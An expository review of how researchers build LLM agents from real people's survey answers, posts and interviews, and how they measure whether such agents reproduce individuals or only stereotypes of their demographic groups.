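# Starting LLM agents from real people's posts, surveys and interviews: identity, traits, opinions and the risk of stereotypes

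## What does it mean to start an agent from a real person?

A simulated agent is a large language model that a researcher has instructed to answer or act as a particular person or kind of person. Researchers ask these agents survey questions, let them post and reply on imitation social networks, and show them products or advertisements, mostly because recruiting real people would be slow or expensive. Some agents play invented characters, while others start from a real individual, called the source person. The researcher turns the source person's questionnaire answers, posts or interview into text and gives it to the model before it answers anything. This step, called initialisation, gives the agent an identity, habits and opinions, and sometimes memories.

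The step is necessary because a language model has no fixed biography. Formally, the model is a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$, which assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, given the text so far. A program draws one of them, appends it to the text and repeats. Since the training text contains a great many speakers, the words so far determine which kind of speaker is likely to continue.

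Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare an LLM agent to an improvising actor, who works out the character while playing it. In their example, a game of twenty questions, a human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, while the model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, an agent will mostly keep to what its persona, the text describing whom to imitate, states. The model fills in whatever the persona leaves open from the range of people who would fit the description, perhaps differently on the next run.

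Commercial chatbots already have a character before they are given a persona. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe how a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text and is then trained further to refine one of them, the helpful Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, a chatbot with no assigned persona answers survey questions as the Assistant, and some of the Assistant's manner may remain even when it is given a persona.

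### Role, trait, stance and memory

Most personas contain up to three kinds of information. A role says who the person is: age, occupation, home, family, party. A trait is a lasting disposition, something about how the person tends to behave, which psychologists usually measure with a questionnaire such as the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A stance is the person's position on one issue or event, and researchers often code it simply as against, neutral or for. Some systems add seed memories, which are events and relationships that the agent has "behind it" when the simulation begins. An invented persona with all four might read:

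> Marta Keller is a 46-year-old nurse in rural Ohio who votes Republican. *(role)* She plans weeks ahead, talks little in company and seldom loses her temper. *(trait)* She supports the wind farm that a company wants to build beside her road. *(stance)* Two winters ago the power failed for four days while her father depended on an oxygen machine at home. *(seed memory)*

The trait sentence should affect Marta's replies on any subject. The stance sentence determines her answer to one question and has little effect on the rest. The memory states no opinion, but the agent can draw on it when a related matter comes up, such as whether the county should pay for backup generators. The party label in the role sentence is hard to classify because it is a fact about who Marta is, but a model can also use it to infer a position on nearly every national issue.

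If we delete the last two sentences and ask the agent about the wind farm, the model has only the description of a quiet, well-organised Republican nurse from rural Ohio. Its most likely answer is whatever its training text associates with such people, which may well be no, although Marta would have said yes.

Working templates look much like this one. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) describes agents built from Twitter conversations around the 2022 Italian election. The prompt gives a name, age, nationality and gender, five adjectives for the Big Five, a political coalition with its principles, and then the agent's current opinions on four topics. Each opinion is a score between −1 and +1 with a short written justification. The political leaning (inferred from the politicians a user retweeted),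 activity level and toxicity of language came from the real accounts. Age and gender came from platform statistics, and every agent began with the opinions of its coalition. So a prompt can have a slot for each ingredient and still contain mostly information about groups.

Other designs divide the material differently. *Learning to Make Friends* (2025) infers a role, a persona description, a topic stance and a communication style from what people wrote. It keeps memory apart from these, in separate stores for conversations, relationships and opinions. In *Identity from the Outside*, Brunet (2026) also separates dispositions from memory, but acknowledges that the boundary is imperfect. Brunet considers such a division useful to the extent that an experimenter can change one component without changing the others. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether an agent resembles Marta because of her temperament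 or because of her memory of the power cut.

### In the prompt or in the weights

The simplest way to supply a person's data is to paste all of it into the prompt with an instruction to imitate the person. For Marta, that takes four sentences. For someone who has posted daily for ten years, it may take more text than the model can accept or use well. The usual solution is retrieval, in which the system stores the record outside the model and, for each question, copies only the passages that seem relevant into the prompt.

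Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, gave the version that many later systems follow. They populated a small video-game town with 25 agents and wrote one paragraph about each. The paragraph for John Lin covers his job in a pharmacy, his wife and son, and what he thinks of the neighbours. The program splits it at the semicolons and stores every phrase as a starting memory, to which it then adds whatever the agent observes. When the agent has to act, each memory receives a score:

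$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the system last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns (tidying a room gets a 2, asking someone out gets an 8). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to a range of 0 to 1, weights them equally, and puts as many of the top-ranked memories into the prompt as will fit. Marta's power cut would probably come up for a question about electricity prices but not for one about school libraries. A memory that the system fails to retrieve has no effect on the answer, and Park and colleagues list missed memories among the most common errors, along with embellished memories and overly formal speech.

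Systems that simulate real accounts still combine a profile with retrieved memories. *MIDSim* (2026), a simulation of how news spreads on social media, builds a profile from a user's bio, social relations, interests and activity, and adds retrieved memories when the agent makes a decision. *PsyMemBehav* (2026) combines psychological traits and platform habits with retrieved memory and the thread the agent is replying to.

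The alternative is fine-tuning, in which the researcher trains the model further on chosen examples. This changes the model's weights (the numbers inside the network) and not only its prompt. Researchers more often train one model on many people and test it on others than train a separate model for each person. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) trained on 3,800 users per language and tested on 650 different ones, and at test time the model still received earlier replies by the user in question. In such a design, fine-tuning teaches the model how to use a person's earlier replies to produce a new one, but the information about that person still comes from the prompt.

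What the training rewards also matters. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a study of agents built from survey answers, describes a project in which Suh and colleagues trained a model on 70,000 pairs of a subpopulation and its responses. This narrowed the gap between predicted and human answer distributions by up to 46%. That is a large gain for estimating how rural Republicans divide on wind power, but it does not show that the model can identify the ones who, like Marta, are in favour.

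*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) notes that written personas are more common because they are cheap and simple, but gives the risk of stereotyped behaviour as one reason to fine-tune on social media data instead. After fine-tuning, most of its models scored higher on a benchmark of human opinions, though one that already scored well did not improve or did slightly worse.

### Invented townspeople and silicon samples

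Neither of the two works from 2023 that shaped this field set out to copy an individual. The townspeople in *Generative Agents* are fictional. Park and colleagues wanted behaviour that an observer would find believable, and tested it by interviewing the agents about their memories and plans. They also gave one agent the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party, and the invitation spread until five agents turned up at the right café at the right time. This is an impressive result about coherence, but there were no real people whose answers could be compared with the agents' answers.

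The other line of work came from political scientists and computer scientists, who coined the term "silicon sample". They wrote short first-person backstories for real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Each backstory covered up to ten facts about the respondent, including race, gender, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, to complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for", and compared the completion with the vote the respondent had reported.

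The purpose was to estimate populations. If $V$ is the vote and $B$ the background, then

$$P(V) = \int P(V \mid B)\, P(B)\, dB$$

and the survey supplies a realistic mix of backgrounds, $P(B)$, while the model supplies the votes that go with each of them. This corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. It requires the model to be right about people with a given background on average, and it asks nothing about how two people with the same background differ.

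The simulated votes matched the reported ones strikingly well for the time. The correlation between them, using a measure suited to yes-or-no data, was 0.90 for the 2012 election, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. But the backstories already included party and ideology, which largely predict how someone votes for president in the United States. For pure independents, whose party label gives little indication of their vote, the match was poor, especially in 2020. The team pointed out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. They warned that their method did not imply an ability to simulate a specific individual. Later users of the technique have not always repeated that warning.

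The problem persists in newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a faster and a slower way of drawing silicon samples from GPT-5.4, and the samples from both differed meaningfully from the human samples.

### From four attributes to a two-hour interview

What a researcher can put into a persona depends on what the source person has left behind or agreed to provide. From the thinnest material to the richest, the usual sources are:

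1. Demographics, a handful of attributes from a form or a survey panel.
2. A self-written paragraph, in which people describe their background and personality in their own words.
3. Posts, meaning the profile text, past messages and replies that an account has accumulated, together with whom it follows and how often it is active.
4. A survey record, the person's answers to many standard questions, without the ones that the researcher holds back for testing.
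5. An interview, in which open questions and follow-ups let people raise matters that no questionnaire would have covered.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared all of these except posts on the same 1,052 Americans, each interviewed for about two hours. The ranking is rough. Thirty replies about football may reveal less about someone's politics than ten survey answers would, and a person who rarely posts leaves almost no text to use.

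A long persona may contain no more information about its source person than a short one. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes the prompts for two kinds of persona. The shorter kind has four lines, for sex, age, education and income. For the longer kind, a language model told to act as a creative writer expands the same data into 120 to 150 words, adding a name, hobbies, a family situation and a most memorable experience. The result reads like a description of a real person, but every added detail is the model's guess at what someone with those four attributes might be like.

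Some simulations do not use real people's data at this level. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) recreated a technology forum with agents that had no memory of their own and whose age, education and interests were drawn at random. No agent corresponds to a real member, but that need not matter here because the researchers wanted to reproduce the forum's overall patterns.

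How closely an agent must match a particular person depends on its use. In survey prediction, the client typically wants totals, and errors about individual respondents can cancel out. A social media simulation may need only to produce realistic traffic, or it may need to predict how a particular account will reply. Market researchers use personas to evaluate products and to write advertisements for a chosen audience. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) cites work in which such advertisements engaged users as well as or better than human-written ones. Personas could reach a type of customer in this way without resembling any particular person.

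All of these methods raise the question of whether the agent resembles its source person or a stereotype of the groups that person belongs to. An agent is a stereotype in this sense if it agrees more with what group membership predicts than with the person. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) warns that models with personas can flatten the differences between individuals and produce stereotyped answers, especially for underrepresented groups. Fluent, natural replies don't rule this out, because a chatbot can seem human without resembling anyone in particular. Brunet therefore separates fidelity to a target person from general human-likeness.

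A fair test of whether Marta's agent reproduces her or a stereotype needs a held-out question, one that she has answered and the model has not seen. Asking about the wind farm would not work, because the persona already contains her answer. The question must also be one on which Marta and her neighbours disagree, because where they agree, a perfect copy of her and a stereotypical rural Republican would give the same reply.

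## How can a faithful copy be told from a stereotype?

Scoring an agent by how close its answers to held-out questions are to the person's can be misleading, because a program that guesses the same answer for everyone can score better than an agent that captures how people differ. Suppose five people answer a question on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. A program that guesses 60 for everyone, with no information about any individual, misses by 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20 points, a mean error of 12. An agent that ranks all five correctly but guesses 15 points too high each time has a mean error of 15.

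Now add a third set of predictions, which contains exactly the right five answers but hands most of them to the wrong people:

| Prediction | Guesses for the five people | Mean error | Spread relative to the people's | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for everyone | 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 12 | 0 | none |
| Right order, 15 points too high | 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
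| Right answers, wrong people | 70, 60, 50, 40, 80 | 16 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row would suit a pollster best, because its average and spread are perfect. The middle row is more useful for learning what each person thinks, because asking a few of the people for their real answers would reveal the 15-point offset that all the predictions share, and subtracting it would correct them. A few real answers can't fix the bottom row, because its predictions contain no information about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that simulated answers can be assigned to people at random and still reproduce the human distribution, and even the treatment effect of an experiment.

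### Baselines and a ceiling

Accuracy figures tend to look high whatever the agent does. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, define accuracy on a numerical scale as

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean absolute error}}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

By this formula the three rows above score 0.88, 0.85 and 0.84. Random answers to the questions in their 19 studies of digital twins scored 0.629, since a random guess on a bounded scale is seldom wrong by the full range. So a score means little until we know what simpler predictions would have achieved. The usual baselines are:

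- A random answer, picked blindly from the options.
- The most common answer or, on a numerical scale, the item mean, repeated for every person. This is the 60 in the example.
- The same model with no persona, also called a generic agent, which shows what the model produces when it has no information about the person.
- A demographic persona. If an agent with a long record of someone's life scores no better than this, the rest of the record has not improved the score.

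An agent with a demographic persona can score only slightly better than always picking the most common answer. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans and scored agents for them on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random answers matched 35% of the participants' own, the most common answer matched 59.3%, and an agent with a demographic persona matched 60.4%.

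Participants did not reproduce all of their own answers either, repeating 79.5% of them when they took the survey again two weeks later. Researchers treat this test-retest consistency as a ceiling, because they can't expect an agent to match Marta's answers more closely than she does herself. Normalised accuracy is the agent's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, so a value of 1 means that the agent predicts the person's answers as well as the person repeats them.

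This adjusts for the ceiling but not for the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. With the figures above, that guess has a normalised accuracy of about 0.75 and the demographic agent about 0.76. The agent's score looks high, but it covers only about 5% of the distance from the most common answer to the ceiling.

A predictor could also exceed the ceiling. A person's first answer partly reflects their mood or chance events that day, so a predictor that captured only their settled opinion could come closer to the second answer than the first one did.

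### Across questions or across people

Correlation seems to avoid these problems, but researchers use the word for two different figures. The first measures whether one person's agent gives high and low answers to the same questions as that person, for example whether the agent's answers rise and fall with Marta's. The second measures whether agents differ on a single question in the same way as the people they copy, for example whether the agents of people who like the wind farm give higher answers than the agents of people who dislike it.

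An agent can do well on the first without any information about Marta. Some statements get high agreement from nearly everyone and others from hardly anyone, so the population average will match the rise and fall of her answers across statements fairly well. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured this for 1,567 people. The average correlation across questions was 0.35 for agents with a full persona and 0.415 for a prediction that used everybody else's mean answer.

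Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, report correlations across questions and across people for several models on the same 17 tasks. Accuracy was between 68% and 72%, and the correlations across questions were medium to large. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than a random baseline.

Only a correlation across people can show that the agents tell individuals apart. But it doesn't measure level or scale, so an agent that placed the five people in the example at 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 would still get a correlation of 1.

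### Taking out the item mean

Ahn and colleagues offer the most thorough attempt so far to separate what an agent gets right about people in general from what it gets right about one person. They begin with the item mean and treat the rest of an answer as the person's deviation from it. Part of the deviation lasts and part would be different on another day. The lasting part has two components. Some people give higher answers than others to almost everything, which is the person signal. Each person also has particular views that this general tendency does not explain, which is the person-by-item signal. For person $p$ and question $i$:

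$$\text{answer}_{pi} = \text{item mean}_i + \text{person signal}_p + \text{person-by-item signal}_{pi} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose people rate the wind farm at 45 out of 100 on average. Marta usually answers 5 points above average, she likes this wind farm 25 points more than that, and a bad night's sleep lowers her answer by 3. She answers 45 + 5 + 25 − 3 = 72. A general description of her temperament might help an agent infer the 5 points. It needs something related to wind farms, such as the memory of the power cut, to infer the 25.

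To score an agent, Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from both the person's answer and the prediction. They then correlate the two deviations over all pairs of person and question, and square the result. A constant guess at the item mean has no deviations and earns nothing. The researchers applied this to four public datasets, using the predictions that earlier teams had released or, in one case, running the released model themselves:

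| Dataset | People and questions | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Squared correlation of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 1,728 people, 133 questions from the digital twin studies | GPT-4.1, full persona | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 2,057 people, 49 questions from the survey behind those twins | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210 | 55,751 people, 556 outcomes of social science experiments | Socrates, fine-tuned on other experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
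| ANES | 4,256 people, 4 political attitude questions | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

(Accuracy is out of 100. Its definition varies between datasets, so it allows comparison only within a row, and in two rows it covers a different set of questions from the last column.)

The item mean beat the model in all four. This comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the item mean comes from other people's real answers to the same question, which the agent never saw and which would not exist for a new question. The models predicted the average human answer fairly well. In the Megastudy, their average prediction for a question correlated 0.77 with it. Ahn and colleagues therefore call the models item-mean surrogates.

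The agents did contain some information about individuals, but very little. When the team reassigned each Megastudy participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, 10,000 times, the squared correlation never rose above 0.036%, compared with 4.44% for the correct pairing.

Inconsistency in people's answers only partly explains why the model predicts their deviations poorly. Participants in Twin-2K-500 answered the 49 questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variance in their deviations was stable, while 38.8% was noise. The stable part consisted of 54.8 points of person-by-item signal and only 6.4 points of person signal, so the lasting differences between people are mostly in how they react to particular questions. The model recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The participants' own earlier answers, which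 the model had not seen, recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal.

The tenth is an average across questions with very different results. On ten items that asked whether participants supported a policy, the model recovered 13.4 points of person-by-item signal. On the 29 other items it recovered 0.4, although people's answers were nearly as stable there. Either the personas contained nothing relevant to those questions or the model failed to use what they contained, and this comparison cannot show which. Another result suggests that the personas contained useful information the model missed. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to the records behind the personas. It reached 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the model's figures. But the regression had learned from other participants' answers to each question, so it and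 the model did not have the same information.

In the Megastudy, agents scored higher when their personas contained more. The squared correlation was 0.10% for an empty persona, 2.19% for one that gave only demographics, and 4.44% for one that included all the person's answers to earlier surveys. Demographics alone thus gave about half of what several hundred answers gave. Switching to GPT-5, DeepSeek or either of two versions of Gemini did not help, with scores between 2.19% and 3.44%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but nothing in the results suggests that they automatically would.

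In the two datasets that allowed a direct comparison, fine-tuning on people's answers taught the models to vary their answers but made them worse at matching answers to individual people. In Megastudy, the spread of the model's answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, while its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.31 points to 1.71. In Twin-2K-500, recovery fell from 5.67 points to 0.52.

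SocSci210 shows a related problem, which is that the benefits of training can fail to carry over to new studies. One version of Socrates scored 7.57% on the studies in its training set but 0.73% on 40 new ones, where an ordinary GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77%. Fine-tuning can work when the test closely resembles the training data. Park and colleagues trained a model on interviews, surveys and the same personality questionnaire they later used to test it, and its scores tracked people's Big Five traits about as well as those of their best prompted agent.

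Few researchers had looked for this pattern. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on LLM surrogates, 52 of them empirical papers that favoured the practice. Of those, 35 went no further than checking averages, 11 also checked distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six included the item mean as a baseline. (One of them was the interview study by Park and colleagues, whose latest version does report the most common answer.)

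The squared correlation also has limits. It is still 1 when every predicted deviation is a tenth of the real one. An offset that changes from question to question lowers the score, even though it carries no information about individuals; removing such offsets raised the Megastudy figure from 4.44% to 5.70%. The measure needs answers on an ordered scale, so it can't assess free-text replies.

### Caricature in written replies

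*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents the best-known method for written replies. Under its definition, a caricature must be recognisable as a particular kind of person (individuation) and must exaggerate what makes that kind of person recognisable (exaggeration). The method measures the two conditions separately.

The model first writes 100 comments for each of three prompts. If the simulation is of a nonbinary person writing about guitar music, for example, the first prompt names both the persona and the topic, the second replaces the persona with "person", and the third keeps the persona but drops the topic.

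The individuation step asks whether the persona makes any difference:

1. A language model for sentences turns each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The researchers train a classifier (a random forest) on 80% of the comments to tell those by the nonbinary persona about guitar music from those by a "person" about guitar music.
3. They test it on the remaining 20%. The share that it sorts correctly is the individuation score, and 0.5 is chance. If the classifier can't do better than that, the comments are no caricature and the procedure stops.

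The exaggeration step asks whether the comments are mainly about the topic or about the persona:

1. A statistical test picks out the words that are typical of the persona with no topic, and those typical of the topic with no persona.
2. Each word gets an embedding, the average over the comments that contain it. Subtracting the mean of the topic words from the mean of the persona words gives an axis $V$ that runs from "talks about the topic" to "talks about the identity".
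3. The researchers compute how closely the comments point along this axis, using the cosine of the angle between them, and rescale the result:

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{\cos(S_{\text{both}}, V) - \cos(S_{\text{topic}}, V)}{\cos(S_{\text{persona}}, V) - \cos(S_{\text{topic}}, V)}$$

Here $S_{\text{both}}$ stands for the comments with both persona and topic, $S_{\text{topic}}$ for those with only the topic, and $S_{\text{persona}}$ for those with only the persona. A score of 0 means that the persona writes about guitar music just as a "person" would, and a score of 1 means that it writes as it would if guitar music had not been mentioned.

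Cheng and colleagues tested this method on GPT-4, then the leading model, with 15 personas, first in online forum posts and then in interview answers. The classifier could tell every persona from the default. In the interviews its accuracy was above 95% for each one, so the first score barely differed between personas. Exaggeration varied more. On the forum it was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas, and low for men and women. When writing about guitar, the nonbinary persona focused on empowerment and an accepting community and hardly mentioned reading music, while the man praised a clear step-by-step guide. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, and the scores fell when the team narrowed "health" in five stages to a detailed question about mental health.

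The advice to ask specific questions seems sound, but both scores compare the model only with itself. An agent can score perfectly on individuation and still be wrong about everyone it represents. A stronger kind of individuation would require it to differ from a generic agent in the ways that a real person does. Similarly, the exaggeration score cannot show whether real nonbinary guitarists would mention their gender more often than others when a prompt introduces them that way.

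The exaggeration score also misses stereotypes that don't involve talking about identity. When asked for a forum comment on no particular topic, the female persona praised her new vacuum cleaner for making housework easier. Cheng and colleagues give this as an example of gender bias, yet the female persona had one of the lower exaggeration scores.

### Closer to the person or to the group

Other tests do use the source person's own answers. Peng and colleagues compare a digital twin's answers with those of its human and those of a generic agent. If the twin is closer to the generic agent than to the human, its persona has not moved it far enough from the model's default. This was the result in the 19 studies. Individuation here means moving away from the default and towards a real person.

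The stereotyping test replaces the generic agent with a demographic one. Suppose Marta's agent answers 100 held-out questions and gives the same answer as her on 65. If it gives the same answer on 80 as an agent given only her age, gender, race and politics, it is 15 points closer to the stereotype than to her. Using this test, Park and colleagues found that agents built from a self-written paragraph were closer to the group, while agents built from interviews and surveys together were slightly closer to the person.

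This comparison favours the group. If Marta changes about a fifth of her answers within two weeks, even an excellent copy will match her on only about 80 questions in 100. Answers from two prompts to the same model have no such limit and may agree on nearly all of them. They also share the model's general tendencies, such as avoiding extreme options, and that agreement would count as stereotyping although it has nothing to do with her group. A lean towards Marta is therefore stronger evidence of a faithful copy than a lean of the same size towards the group is of a stereotype.

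Another test measures the share of variation in answers, across the whole sample, that group membership explains. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compares this share in people and in models. On the General Social Survey, political views explained about 10% of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the share was 1.5% in people and up to 67% in the simulated answers. The models included two from the Claude family, so caricature did not end with the 2023 version of GPT-4.

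These numbers can arise in two ways. The model may exaggerate the differences between groups, or it may shrink the differences within them. Suppose two equally large groups average 45 and 55 on some question, with a standard deviation of 15 inside each. Group membership then explains 10% of the variation. If the simulated groups have the same averages but a standard deviation of only 4, the share rises to 61%. So a model could produce the whole effect by making members of each group give much the same answer, without exaggerating any group's average opinion. *When Synthetic Users Fail* calls the simulated population a caricature and contrasts this with flattening, the blurring of differences between groups. The share of explained variation rules out that kind of flattening, but not a loss of variety within each group.

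### Spread and gaps between groups

Researchers usually measure variance compression by dividing the standard deviation of the agents' answers to a question by that of the people's answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread. In the four datasets of Ahn and colleagues, the median ratio was 0.49 for SocSci210, 0.58 for Twin-2K-500, 0.63 for the Megastudy and 0.99 for ANES. The ANES median covers only four questions, and GPT-3's answers varied too little on two of them.

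A low ratio can be appropriate, because the best guess at an uncertain answer is often nearer the middle than the answer itself. With 38.8% noise in people's deviations, an agent that gave the best possible guess at everyone's settled view would have a ratio of about 0.78. This is fine for predicting Marta's answers, but it misleads a researcher who treats the answers as a sample of the public, for instance when calculating how many participants a study needs. A ratio of 1 is little evidence of a faithful copy, as the fine-tuned Megastudy model shows. The distribution can also have the right amount of spread but the wrong shape. Park and colleagues point out that a simulation can predict each person's answers well and still compress the variance of the sample and overstate how closely people's attitudes are related.

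Finally, an average over all participants can hide that agents work much better for some groups than for others. Park and colleagues measure this gap with the demographic parity difference, which is the accuracy for the best-served group minus the accuracy for the worst-served one. On the General Social Survey, the consistency of participants' own answers over two weeks differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so a gap of that size in the agents' accuracy may not come from the model. Small groups can also have extreme scores by chance, and a gap of zero may mean that the agents are equally inaccurate for every group.

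Guessing the item mean for everyone can also produce a gap in accuracy between groups, even though it uses no information about them. A constant guess in the middle of the scale is closest to people with moderate opinions and furthest from people at either end. Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for political moderates than for people with strong views. That gap alone doesn't show whether the model misrepresents committed liberals and conservatives or just gives everyone moderate answers.

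## Why do short role descriptions produce stereotypes?

A demographic persona states only group memberships, so an agent that starts from one has no information about Marta's support for the wind farm. The agent could still avoid being a stereotype if, over many runs, its yes and no answers matched the split among nurses in rural Ohio, but agents with demographic personas seldom achieve this in practice.

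The problem was already visible in 2023, when political scientists gave ChatGPT 3.5 the demographic and political attributes of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies. They asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly each respondent felt towards groups such as Muslims, liberals and the Republican Party. The overall averages were fairly close to the human ones, but simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and the errors within parties often reached 10 to 20 points. In regressions of the ratings on the respondents' attributes, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of these had the opposite sign. The simulated ratings also varied too little, so a researcher who used them to plan a study of party hostility would have recruited 33 people, when the human data called for almost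 ten times as many.

Newer models still have this problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 640 profiles of invented South Korean citizens to OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. The profiles were balanced by sex, age, education and region, and each included a short life story. The agents chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. On average, the share of agents in a demographic group choosing a position differed from the real share by 29 percentage points.

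The team also checked whether the agents got the direction of group differences right, such as whether older people support a policy more than younger ones. The agents got 49 of 110 comparisons right and 51 backwards, and the other 10 were ties. Many of the real differences were small and may partly be due to chance, but the agents did no better on the 39 that exceeded 5 points, getting 14 right and 19 backwards. The other five models, which included Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, got between 29 and 51 directions right.

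To find out what the persona contributed, the team removed it in steps. They took away the life story first, then the attributes, which left only the statement that the agent was a South Korean citizen, and finally that statement too. The table gives the percentage choosing the first of the two positions on three of the questions:

| Question | Full persona | Attributes only | "Korean citizen" | No persona | Real survey |
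|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt to climate change first, or switch to clean energy first | 97 | 89 | 19 | 1 | 70 |
| Support renewable energy first, or recycling technology first | 12 | 76 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| Ease the income limits on housing loans, or give young families priority for new homes | 98 | 97 | 50 | 49 | 53 |
| Average gap from the survey, all eight questions | 31 | 30 | 39 | 41 | |

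The four attributes reduced the average gap by about 10 points, and adding the life story did not reduce it further. On the housing question, the attributes made the answers less accurate because nearly every agent chose the same side. The model happened to be almost exactly right without them.

### Filling the gaps with what is typical

When a model fills gaps in personas with the typical answer, the simulated group can become a caricature even if each answer is the best available guess. For example, about 83% of Black voters supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential election, so Harris is the best guess for any one Black voter. But if the model makes that guess for every Black voter, the simulated group supports her unanimously.

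Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, got this result when GPT-4.1 voted on behalf of personas described by age, sex, race and state. In California, 98.2% of the personas voted for Harris and none for Donald Trump, although 38.5% of real Californian voters chose Trump. GPT-4.1 picked the right winner in eight of nine states, but this was easier in six of the nine because they reliably vote for one party and the persona named the state.

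The same loss of variety shows up within much narrower groups. The Korean study also used an original questionnaire in which people pick a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two real respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time. Two agents who shared those attributes did so 46% to 47% of the time, even though their life stories differed.

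Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for the people whom a simulation leaves out. They treat one person's answers to 100 survey questions as a single point, and measure how far each real person is from the nearest simulated one:

$$\text{respondent coverage gap} = \frac{d^{95}_{\text{human} \to \text{simulated}}}{d^{95}_{\text{human} \to \text{human}}}$$

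Here $d^{95}$ is the 95th percentile of these distances, so it reflects the people whom the simulation covers worst. The denominator is the 95th percentile of the distances from each real person to the nearest other real person. A second sample of real people would score about 1. Six models with demographic personas scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes, and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the American National Election Studies. A program that drew each answer from the human distribution, independently of the person's other answers, scored 1.16 and 1.25, though it had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the same people it had to cover. Larger models such as GPT-5.4 did better, but none did as well as a simple statistical model that also captured how answers to pairs of questions are related.

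With some models, including Llama-3.3-70B, every simulated respondent answered much like some real person, while many real people had no simulated respondent who answered like them. We would expect this if the model kept producing typical members of each group. But on the election survey, three of the six models also produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent, and a tendency to produce typical members does not explain that.

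### Letting the model write the biography

When a model expands the attributes into a biography, it fills the same gaps earlier, and its guesses become part of the persona. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured the effect with about a million personas and six open models. Their personas came in four kinds, each with more model-written content than the one before:

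1. Basic personas give age, sex, race and state, drawn from census data without any help from a model.
2. Objective personas add facts such as income, education and occupation, which the model picks from fixed lists.
3. Subjective personas add matters such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, in the model's own words.
4. Descriptive personas are free-form portraits that the model writes around the basic facts.

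When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them, the basic personas came closest to the 2024 election result. The vote moved left as the model wrote more, and the Democrats won every state with the descriptive personas. The same drift appeared for the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results were presumably in the training text, and when one model wrote the personas and another voted. Outside politics, the more elaborate personas were more likely to prefer an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap, polluting one, the liberal arts to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*.

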